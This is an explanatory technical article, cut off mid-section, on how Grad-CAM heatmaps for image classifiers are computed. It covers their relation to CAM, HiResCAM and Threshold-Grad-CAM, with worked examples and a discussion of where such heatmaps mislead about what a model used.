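# Grad-CAM: locating and changing the decisions of vision models, and its limits for semantic segmentation

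## Background: how a vision model decides, and what it means to locate a decision

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that works on images. Given a picture and one possible answer, such as "dog", it produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that counted towards that answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, and researchers routinely compare newer explanation methods with it.

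An experiment in the 2019 version of that paper shows what people hope to get from such a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues took VGG-16, a standard image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses. The training and validation photos were the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on the validation photos but got only 82% right on a test set with a balanced mix of men and women in both jobs. The heatmaps for its predictions fell on people's faces and hair, which fitted its mistakes. It had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, men appeared in 78% of the doctor photos and women in 93% of the nurse photos. The researchers added photos of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of photos per class the same,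 and retrained the classifier. Test accuracy rose to 90%, and in the published examples the heatmaps now fell on white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The heatmap addresses only where in the image the evidence lay, not what property the model used there or whether the output would have been different without that property. The heatmap alone therefore doesn't show that the model used gender.

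A heatmap over a face covers hair length, make-up and any beard or hat without distinguishing between them. Tong and Kagal (2020) faced this problem in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* when they rebuilt the doctor and nurse test. They had to judge by eye whether each heatmap pointed to gender. They counted a highlighted hijab, because only women wear one, but not a surgical cap, because both sexes do. The two heatmaps could have the same shape and position, so telling them apart depended on the judges' knowledge of headgear.

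Tong and Kagal also controlled how skewed the training data was, which the original experiment had not done. They trained five versions of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, on sets ranging from only male doctors and female nurses, through an even mix, to the reverse. The version trained on only male doctors and female nurses recognised 81.0% of male doctors but 62.8% of female ones. The even mix nearly closed the gap, with 79.4% and 82.2%. The heatmaps changed little, falling on the face, head or hair in 38 of 200 cases for the skewed model and 32 of 200 for the balanced one, a difference small enough to be chance. Tong and Kagal concluded that a heatmap on a face does not necessarily mean that the prediction would change without the bias. In the original experiment, the heatmaps correctly suggested a bias, but the retraining did more to confirm it.

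To learn whether part of an image affects a model's output, researchers have to change that part and check the result. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, did this with a Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses. This older design summarises an image's local textures as one long list of statistics. The heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than Grad-CAM, centred on the lower left corner of certain photos, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photos in the dataset had one. Cutting out the tag markedly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari switched the answer from "car" to "horse".

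The cut-and-paste test matters because explanation methods can highlight a feature whether or not it was informative in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks learned to rely on the watermark, and their area under the ROC curve (a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. Yet five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including the networks trained without it. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods marked that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Grad-CAM was not among the five methods, so the result may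 not apply to it, but layer-wise relevance propagation was, with the settings from the horse study. A highlighted source tag alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the horse classifier relied on it, and the conclusion rests on the test with the Ferrari.

### Inside the classifier

VGG-16 is a convolutional network. Each of its convolutional layers has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. A filter slides across the image and computes one value at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. These values form a grid called a feature map, or channel, and each value is called an activation. Filters in the first layer respond to simple patterns, such as edges. Filters in later layers take earlier feature maps as input and respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects.

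The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each feature map is 14 × 14 cells, so for the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square, though its value depends on a much wider area. The map still roughly preserves position, so an activation in its top left corresponds to the top left of the photo. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its features are fairly abstract but retain some spatial information, which the later layers discard.

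Those remaining layers turn the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM uses the class score from before this conversion.

The "gradient" in the method's name is the rate at which the class score changes when one activation changes slightly while the others stay fixed. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the "nurse" score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. A network can compute these rates for every activation at once in a backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers. (The forward pass is the ordinary run from image to scores.) Training uses the same computation, so any standard software can do it. But a gradient describes only small changes. Where a score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though deleting the activation would lower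 the score. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such heatmaps, that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not be causal contribution.

Another building block is global average pooling, which replaces a whole feature map by its mean. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and the map has $Z$ cells, then the pooled value is

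$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}.$$

Global average pooling reduces a 14 × 14 map to a single number, which discards all information about position. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a replacement for the large final layers of a classifier, which tend to overfit. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used it to locate the evidence for a class. If a class score is a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, applying the same weights to the maps before pooling shows which places the score came from. This method, class activation mapping (CAM), is the direct predecessor of Grad-CAM, but it works only for networks that pool in this way just before the output. Grad-CAM avoids this restriction by averaging the gradients of the class score over each feature map and using those averages as the weights.

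Many current vision models are not convolutional. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the base version). The model adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between all the vectors, and at the end the model computes its answer from the class token.

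A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches. Their activations, arranged in the original order, form a 14 × 14 grid with 768 "channels", which has the same form as the output of a convolutional layer. The likeness is partly superficial because a convolutional network has locality built into every layer, whereas in a transformer the vector for a patch of sky may carry a good deal of information about the boat below it after several rounds of self-attention.

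All the models so far give one answer for a whole image. Semantic segmentation asks for much more: a class for every single pixel, with "background" as one of the options. To grade the result, researchers usually take the region that the model has marked as, say, "boat", compare it with the region that a person marked, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two regions overlap}}{\text{area that they cover together}}.$$

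If two regions of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, they cover 150 pixels in total, so their IoU is one third. Identical regions have an IoU of 1. mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

### On the object, or true to the model

If a classifier correctly labels a photo "boat" and the heatmap highlights the water, the heatmap may still be right, because the classifier may be relying on the water. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports such a case in a Fisher vector classifier, the same one that relied on the tag in the horse photos. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare this classifier's heatmaps with those of a deep neural network on a public set of everyday photos. On boats, the two were not far apart in average precision (a score that rewards ranking true boats above everything else), with 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20%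 for the network. The network's heatmaps fell mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the water underneath, both in single photos and in an average over many.

That second heatmap has poor localisation but may still be faithful. Localisation is the degree to which a heatmap falls on the object that people have annotated, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model used. If the classifier relied on water, the heatmap is right, and a neat outline of the hull would have been wrong. Bach and colleagues had some evidence that the heatmaps were faithful. When they scrambled image regions in order of their relevance in the heatmaps, the classifier's scores fell faster than with a random order. They expected the classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water. A user would want to know that, but a heatmap chosen for its good localisation would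 not show it.

Localisation is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires boxes or outlines drawn by people. Faithfulness has no such reference to compare against, so Selvaraju and colleagues approximated it by covering patches of an image one at a time, recording how far the class score moved, and checking whether Grad-CAM ranked the patches in a similar order. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, both far below 1, which would be perfect agreement.

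The two standards are still easy to confuse. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) scored five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on 11 models and three sets of images with annotated masks. It explicitly defines "explanation quality" as agreement with the masks. Larger models mostly did no better than smaller ones, and some models predicted well even though their localisation scores were near zero. Those models may have used something outside the annotated area, as the boat classifier did, or the heatmaps may have misrepresented what they used. The coarseness of the heatmaps could also have contributed. In one of the sets, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the average mask covers 1.4% of the image. The last feature maps of a ResNet, one of the network families in the study, are 7 × 7 at that image size,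 so each cell covers about 2%.

### Why Grad-CAM became the usual baseline

The main reason is convenience. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, which can stop at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Covering up an image one patch at a time requires a forward pass for every patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that Grad-CAM reduces the work by roughly a factor of ten.

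Grad-CAM also works on the original model, with no retraining or change of architecture. Using CAM on VGG-16 requires replacing its final layers and retraining, which raised its error on ImageNet from 30.38% to 33.40%. CAM then explains a different and slightly worse classifier. Grad-CAM can explain any output with a gradient, including a class score, a word in a caption or the answer to a question about the picture.

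Grad-CAM has become widely used. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) listed 31,032 citations for it, against 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, a 2018 refinement. In medicine, where clinicians often want to see what a prediction is based on, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of 32 studies. These numbers reflect how easy the method is to run and are little evidence that its heatmaps are faithful.

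Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and a vision transformer has no single obvious feature map to apply it to. The user must pick a layer, a point within that layer, and a way of averaging the gradients. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible combinations for one standard model. On a photo of a terrier, some of these highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some produced an almost inverted heatmap. In the last layer, averaging the gradients over the patches can leave the heatmap nearly blank, because only the class token feeds the answer. Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformer-based models. For the method, 101 of them cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other work designed for convolutional networks. When a paper compares its new method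 with "Grad-CAM" on a vision transformer and gives no further details, readers cannot tell which of these heatmaps was used in the comparison.

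## How Grad-CAM is computed and what the numbers mean

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), and CAM is the easier of the two to interpret because its values average out to the class score. In the networks that CAM requires, the class score is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. With $w_k^c$ as the learned weight for feature map $k$ and class $c$, it is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

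The second form only changes the order of addition. The part in brackets depends on a single location, and CAM uses it as the value of the heatmap there:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The class score is therefore the mean of the map. Networks usually also add a bias to each class score, a constant that isn't tied to any location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. The two maps differ only in the weights applied to the same feature maps.

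AlexNet also needs new final layers and retraining before CAM can work on it, and it lost more accuracy than VGG-16 did. The share of photos on which its first guess was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers lowered that to 44.9%.

### From a score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients, so the network can have any layers between the feature maps and the score, as long as gradients can pass through them.

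The user begins by choosing a target score $y^c$, and the heatmap depends heavily on this choice. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering model a photo of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. The heatmap covered the red lower part when the target was "red", the yellow cap when it was "yellow", and the whole hydrant when it was "yellow and red". For a classifier, the class score is a better target than the probability. The probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one, so a very confident prediction would give a weak signal.

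The next choice is a layer, usually the last convolutional one. A forward pass gives the activations $A^k_{ij}$, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the target score with respect to each of them. Averaging these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map gives its channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

If every cell of feature map $k$ rose by the same tiny amount, the score would change by $Z\alpha_k^c$ times that amount. The channel weight $\alpha_k^c$ describes the feature map as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the score is sensitive to a feature only in one corner of the image. A later variant called HiResCAM keeps the separate gradients instead of averaging them.

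Location comes in only with the next step, which multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds up the results and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero. The result has the same coarse grid as the feature maps. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Finally, it rescales the values to run from 0 to 1:

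$$L^c_{\text{shown}} = \frac{L^c - \min L^c}{\max L^c - \min L^c}.$$

The channel weights are informative on their own. Selvaraju and colleagues used an existing technique to name each channel after the visual concept it responds to, then listed the channels with the highest and lowest weights for a prediction. For a photo classified as a bookstore, the highest weights belonged to channels for concepts such as books and shelves, and the lowest to channels for sky, road, water and cars. The heatmap loses this information because it adds all the channels together.

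### Why CAM is a special case, with an example

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradients are easy to work out by hand. The score is $y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$, so raising one activation in feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

This gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging changes nothing and $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. The weighted sum of feature maps is then

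$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}M^c_{ij},$$

which is the CAM map divided by a constant. Rescaling removes the constant, and only the ReLU still separates the two methods. GoogLeNet, a classifier that already ends in global average pooling, gives a practical check. When Selvaraju and colleagues used both methods to draw boxes around objects, the error rates were identical, at 60.09% for the top prediction and 49.34% for the top five.

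Suppose a network has only two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with class weights 2 and −1 and no bias. The pooled values are 1.5 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. With four cells per map, the channel weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25. The map before the ReLU is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-0.75\\-0.25&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

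The map's entries add up to 2, the class score, so in this case the map divides the score exactly among the four locations. Setting activations to zero confirms this. Setting the 4 in the top left to zero lowers the score by 2, from 2 to 0. Setting only the 3 in the top right to zero instead raises the score by 0.75, from 2 to 2.75.

This exactness depends on the score being a weighted sum of the pooled values. If the score is instead the square of the first pooled value, 1.5² = 2.25, the gradient in each cell is 0.75 and the map's entries add up to 4.5, twice the score. If a later step caps the score at 1, the pooled value of 1.5 is already above the cap, so small changes to it have no effect. All the gradients are then zero and the map is blank, even though deleting the feature map would take the score from 1 to 0. VGG-16 has several layers with ReLUs between its last feature maps and the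 class scores, so the values in its heatmaps are not shares of the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of these later layers, meaning that it approximates the layers as a weighted sum, which is accurate only for small changes.

### What the last steps discard

In the example, the ReLU sets the two negative entries to zero and leaves 2 and 1. These add up to 3, more than the class score of 2, because the ReLU removes the evidence against the class. The gap can be much larger. If every value in $A^2$ were ten times as large, the class score would fall from 2 to −7, but the channel weights and the heatmap after the ReLU would stay the same.

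Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only evidence for a class, since they expected negative locations to belong to other objects in the photo. Removing it raised their error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%, so the ReLU is useful for finding the object. But the negative values are at least as important for understanding why a score came out low. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, leaves the ReLU off by default so that users can see the sign of each value.

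Rescaling always sets the strongest location to 1, however little it contributed to the score, so the heatmap doesn't show the absolute size of the values. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photo of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to such manipulation. The result also means that a clear heatmap on a dog is no evidence that the model predicts a dog.

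The values before rescaling are more informative here. In another test, the researchers rejected a predicted class as absent from the photo if the highest value in its heatmap was below a threshold. This wouldn't work after rescaling, because every heatmap that isn't blank would have a maximum of 1.

Enlarging the heatmap loses no information, but it can make the heatmap look more precise than it is. Bilinear interpolation computes all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 heatmap from the 196 values in a 14 × 14 grid, so the smooth contours of a typical heatmap come from the interpolation. Even if a contour follows the outline of a dog's head, the model did not compute that outline. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each value, would show the same information in a grid of squares.

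A heatmap can show finer detail only if the network's feature maps have a finer grid. The original GoogLeNet ends in 7 × 7 feature maps. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* removed some of its later layers to get a 14 × 14 grid and retrained the network, which reduced localization error from 60.09% to 56.40% but raised classification error from 31.9% to 35.0%.

### Choosing the layer

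Earlier layers give worse heatmaps, even though their grids are finer. Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for "tiger cat" at different depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the earlier the layer, the less well the heatmap picked out the cat. Filters in earlier layers respond to edges and other simple patterns, which other objects in the image also have. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar heatmaps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its grid. Only heatmaps from the last group of layers with the same grid size picked out the cat and the dog correctly.

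Averaging the gradients may partly explain this. An edge filter responds to edges all over the image, and an edge on the cat's ear may raise the score while an edge on the sofa has no effect. A single weight for the whole feature map cannot capture that difference. LayerCAM, a variant that Eshghi and colleagues describe in their review, uses the positive gradients at individual locations and can produce usable heatmaps from earlier layers.

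The usual advice to use the last convolutional layer is therefore based on how well its heatmaps line up with objects, which doesn't establish that they describe the model most faithfully. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a popular open-source implementation, lists common layer choices for each type of network and includes the option of averaging heatmaps from several layers if the user is unsure. The average may look more stable, but it combines slightly different measurements, since each layer's heatmap describes the effect of that layer's own features on the score.

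### The negated map and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a version that reverses the sign of every gradient, so that each channel weight changes from $\alpha_k^c$ to $-\alpha_k^c$. The other steps stay the same. In the worked example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map after the ReLU is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

These are the two values that the ordinary heatmap left out, now positive. The same holds for any network, because negating all the channel weights negates every value in the map. Showing both versions side by side on the same scale would restore everything that the ReLU removes.

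The researchers call these maps counterfactual explanations, on the grounds that removing what is in the highlighted regions would make the model more confident in the class. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the negated map for "cat" would ideally highlight the dog. The map only predicts the effect of removing these regions, since nothing is actually removed from the image. This prediction is exact in the worked example, but it may be inexact in a deeper network because it relies on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, and removing a dog is a large change.

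Guided Grad-CAM adds detail to the coarse heatmap. It enlarges the heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation, a method that carries the gradient back to the input pixels and sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail, such as a tiger cat's stripes, ears and eyes, but its images for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. The product keeps this detail only where the Grad-CAM heatmap is high. When people were asked which of two objects a visualization represented, they were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

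In the combined picture, the information about the class comes from the coarse heatmap. The sharp lines come from a method that would have drawn almost the same lines for "dog", so stripes on a tiger cat don't show that the model identified it by its stripes.

### Vision transformers

On a vision transformer, the most direct substitute for feature maps is the grid of patch vectors, with each position within the vectors as a channel. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial, builds such a grid by dropping the class token and arranging the other 144 vectors in 12 rows of 12. If $x_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of the vector for patch $i$, and there are $N$ patches, the two Grad-CAM formulas become

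$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ik}}, \qquad L_i^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, x_{ik}\Big).$$

These formulas give a blank heatmap when applied to the output of the last layer of a standard vision transformer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the gradients there are zero for every vector except the class token, so all the channel weights are zero.

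For vision transformers, pytorch-grad-cam suggests one remedy, which is to use the normalised vectors that enter the last block's self-attention step. The patches can still influence the class token through self-attention, so their gradients are not zero.

Another remedy is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch vectors. This gives a heatmap even at the last layer, but it assumes that a given entry means the same in a patch vector as in the class token. That is doubtful because classification leaves the other vectors in the last layer untrained (Cheng et al., 2025). *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it applies the classifier's weights directly to the final patch vectors in a transformer version of CAM. If the classifier reads only the class token, the map's values do not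 add up to the class score.

Some transformers average the patch vectors instead of using a class token. If the class score is a weighted sum of the average's components, the proof for CAM applies unchanged, and a map computed from those patch vectors divides the score exactly among them. But self-attention has already mixed information between the patches, so a high value for a patch of sky may reflect the boat below it.

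A third construction uses attention values. In each self-attention step, several parallel units called heads each compute how strongly the class token draws on each patch. The values for one head form a grid that can serve as a feature map, with the heads as channels. Chefer and colleagues found this the best way to apply Grad-CAM to a transformer when they needed it for comparison with their own method. The resulting heatmap means something different, because an attention value measures how much the class token takes from a patch, not what the patch contains. The attention values are the same whichever class the user asks about, so only the gradients tie the heatmap to a class.

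Wall and colleagues audited 175 papers and found 13 distinct adaptations of Grad-CAM to transformers that were described in enough detail to analyse. Six use patch vectors or similar activations, and seven use attention. Only 26 of the 175 papers justified their version or cited work that did. Wall and colleagues don't recommend a single version, but they ask researchers to state the layer, the values used as feature maps, the target score, how the class token was treated and how the averaging was done. The layer needs to be stated because the rule of thumb from convolutional networks, which is to use the last layer, does not always suit transformers. In their examples from one standard transformer, middle layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last.

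### Negative activations and Threshold-Grad-CAM

Transformers also break the assumption that activations are never negative. In VGG-16, the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, so a location can count in favour of a class only through a channel with a positive weight, where a feature is present and raises the class score. The vectors in a transformer also contain negative numbers. A negative activation times a negative weight is positive, so Grad-CAM can highlight a location because a feature that lowers the class score is especially weak there. A negative activation in a channel with a positive weight can also cancel out evidence from other channels at the same location.

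This may have affected a result in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier, 2024). Chamas and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from eight image classifiers with human maps from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a photo that are most informative for recognising the object. The rank correlation with the human maps was between 0.61 and 0.76 for six of the models, but only 0.17 for CAFormer and −0.04 for ConvFormer, two related models. They concluded that the heatmaps for these two were no more informative than random ones.

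They suspect StarReLU, an activation function that both models use in place of an ordinary ReLU. It includes a learned scale and a learned constant, so its output can be negative. When Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps, negative values can cancel positive ones, and the ReLU at the end then deletes whatever has dropped below zero. Their repair, Threshold-Grad-CAM, applies the ReLU to each weighted feature map before adding them up:

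$$S = \sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(\alpha_k^c A^k\big).$$

It then divides the result by its maximum and sets values below 0.3 to zero. The correlation with the human maps rose to 0.56 for CAFormer and 0.71 for ConvFormer. It also rose for the other six models, from 0.61 to 0.71 for ResNet-50, for example, though the gain for the largest ConvNeXt model was negligible.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Threshold-Grad-CAM |
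|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| CAFormer | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ConvNeXt (base) | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| FastViT (SA24) | 0.76 | 0.79 |

*Rank correlation with human ClickMe maps, from Chamas and colleagues.*

The improvement for ConvFormer is too large to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Chamas and colleagues moved the ReLU and added the threshold at the same time, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed. They also set the threshold to 0.3 because that value worked best on ClickMe, the same dataset the scores come from.

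Agreement with people measures localisation, and Threshold-Grad-CAM may well make the heatmaps less faithful. At a location where the first feature map from the worked example has the value 4 and the second has the value 12, the contributions are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and −0.25 × 12 = −3. Together they lower the class score by 1, so Grad-CAM shows nothing there. Threshold-Grad-CAM removes the −3 before adding and shows 2, which equals the highest value in the original example.

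## When the heatmap marks places the model did not use

Averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM mark the wrong places even when no activation is negative. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this problem to the channel weight. Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by this one number, so the weighted map keeps the original's pattern, with every sign reversed if the weight is negative.

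Because of the layers after the feature map, an activation may raise the class score at one location, lower it at another and have no effect at a third. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across locations before drawing the heatmap, which removes these differences.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has a single feature map $A$ of 2 × 2 cells. To get the class score, it multiplies each activation by a weight specific to that position, adds up the results and adds a bias of 5:

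$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b = 5.$$

The score is −1 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 5 = 3. Because the score is a weighted sum, the gradient in each cell is the weight there. The channel weight is the average of the four gradients, (−1 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is identical to the feature map. Its highest value is 4, in the top left, followed by 2 in the bottom right.

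But the top left contributes −4 to the score. Setting that activation to zero raises the score from 3 to 7. The bottom right is the only location that supports the class, and setting it to zero lowers the score from 3 to 1.

The channel weight is positive because the two cells with weights of 2 outweigh the −1 in the average. But the activations in those two cells are zero, so their weights have no effect on the score for this image.

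Grad-CAM can also mark places that have no effect on the score. If the weights were 0 in the top left and bottom right and 2 in the other two cells, their average would still be 1 and the heatmap would look the same. The score would then equal the bias, 5, and changing either marked activation would not affect it.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location and then adds up the channels:

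$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

As with Grad-CAM, software then usually applies a ReLU, rescales the map and enlarges it.

HiResCAM is exact for the last convolutional layer of any network that has only one fully connected layer after it. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every activation at every location, so the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b.$$

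The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$. Substituting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y^c = \sum_{i,j} H^c_{ij} + b.$$

Each value in the map is therefore the exact amount that its location adds to the score, and it correctly forecasts what happens when someone sets all the activations there to zero. In the worked example, the map is

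$$\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its values add up to −2, and the bias of 5 brings the score to 3. After the ReLU, only the bottom right remains.

For the same kind of network, Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights $w^k_{ij}$ with their average over the feature map. The network never uses that average, so the resulting products aren't part of how it computes the score.

The proof applies to cells in the feature map. Each cell's activation depends on a wide area of the image, so even an exact map of the cells doesn't show exactly which pixels mattered.

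### How much the two maps differ

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on the validation images of Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday photos with 20 annotated classes. They used variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, with the global average pooling removed and a single fully connected layer at the end. For such networks, the HiResCAM map shows which locations the model used, so they measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each Grad-CAM map and the corresponding HiResCAM map.

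The average distance depended heavily on the class. It ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes in the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes in the DenseNet variant. Birds and cats also had distances above 2 in both networks. For scale, two maps with values from 0 to 1 are a distance of 3 apart if they differ by 1 in nine cells and match everywhere else. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so these figures measure Grad-CAM's error but are not an independent test of HiResCAM.

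The researchers also asked crowd workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs, without telling them which method had produced which map. Workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, and they could answer that the two were the same. Five workers answered each question about each pair, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 people.

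Workers chose Grad-CAM's map over HiResCAM's more often as the smoother or rounder one for all 20 classes, as the more focused one for 18, and as the bigger one for 16. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% of answers calling the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 68% the HiResCAM highlight.

Someone choosing by eye would therefore probably prefer Grad-CAM, although HiResCAM is exact for this network. The larger Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the annotated objects overall. This can be useful for segmentation, but it isn't evidence that the maps are faithful to the model.

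Grad-CAM can also leave out places that the model used. In one photo of a potted plant, its heatmap covered only the plant, which suggested that the model had recognised the plant without using its surroundings. HiResCAM showed that other parts of the photo had also contributed.

In medical images, this kind of error can point to the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin give two examples of lung abnormalities from a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor might conclude from the Grad-CAM heatmaps that the network had learned something irrelevant. But these are two selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

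### A classifier that cannot use the bottom of the image

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests heatmaps by preventing part of the image from affecting the class score, so any highlight there must be wrong.

The analysis begins with a theorem about a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one fully connected layer. The filter values and weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, except that the fully connected layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The lower half of the image therefore cannot influence the score, apart from small effects at the boundary.

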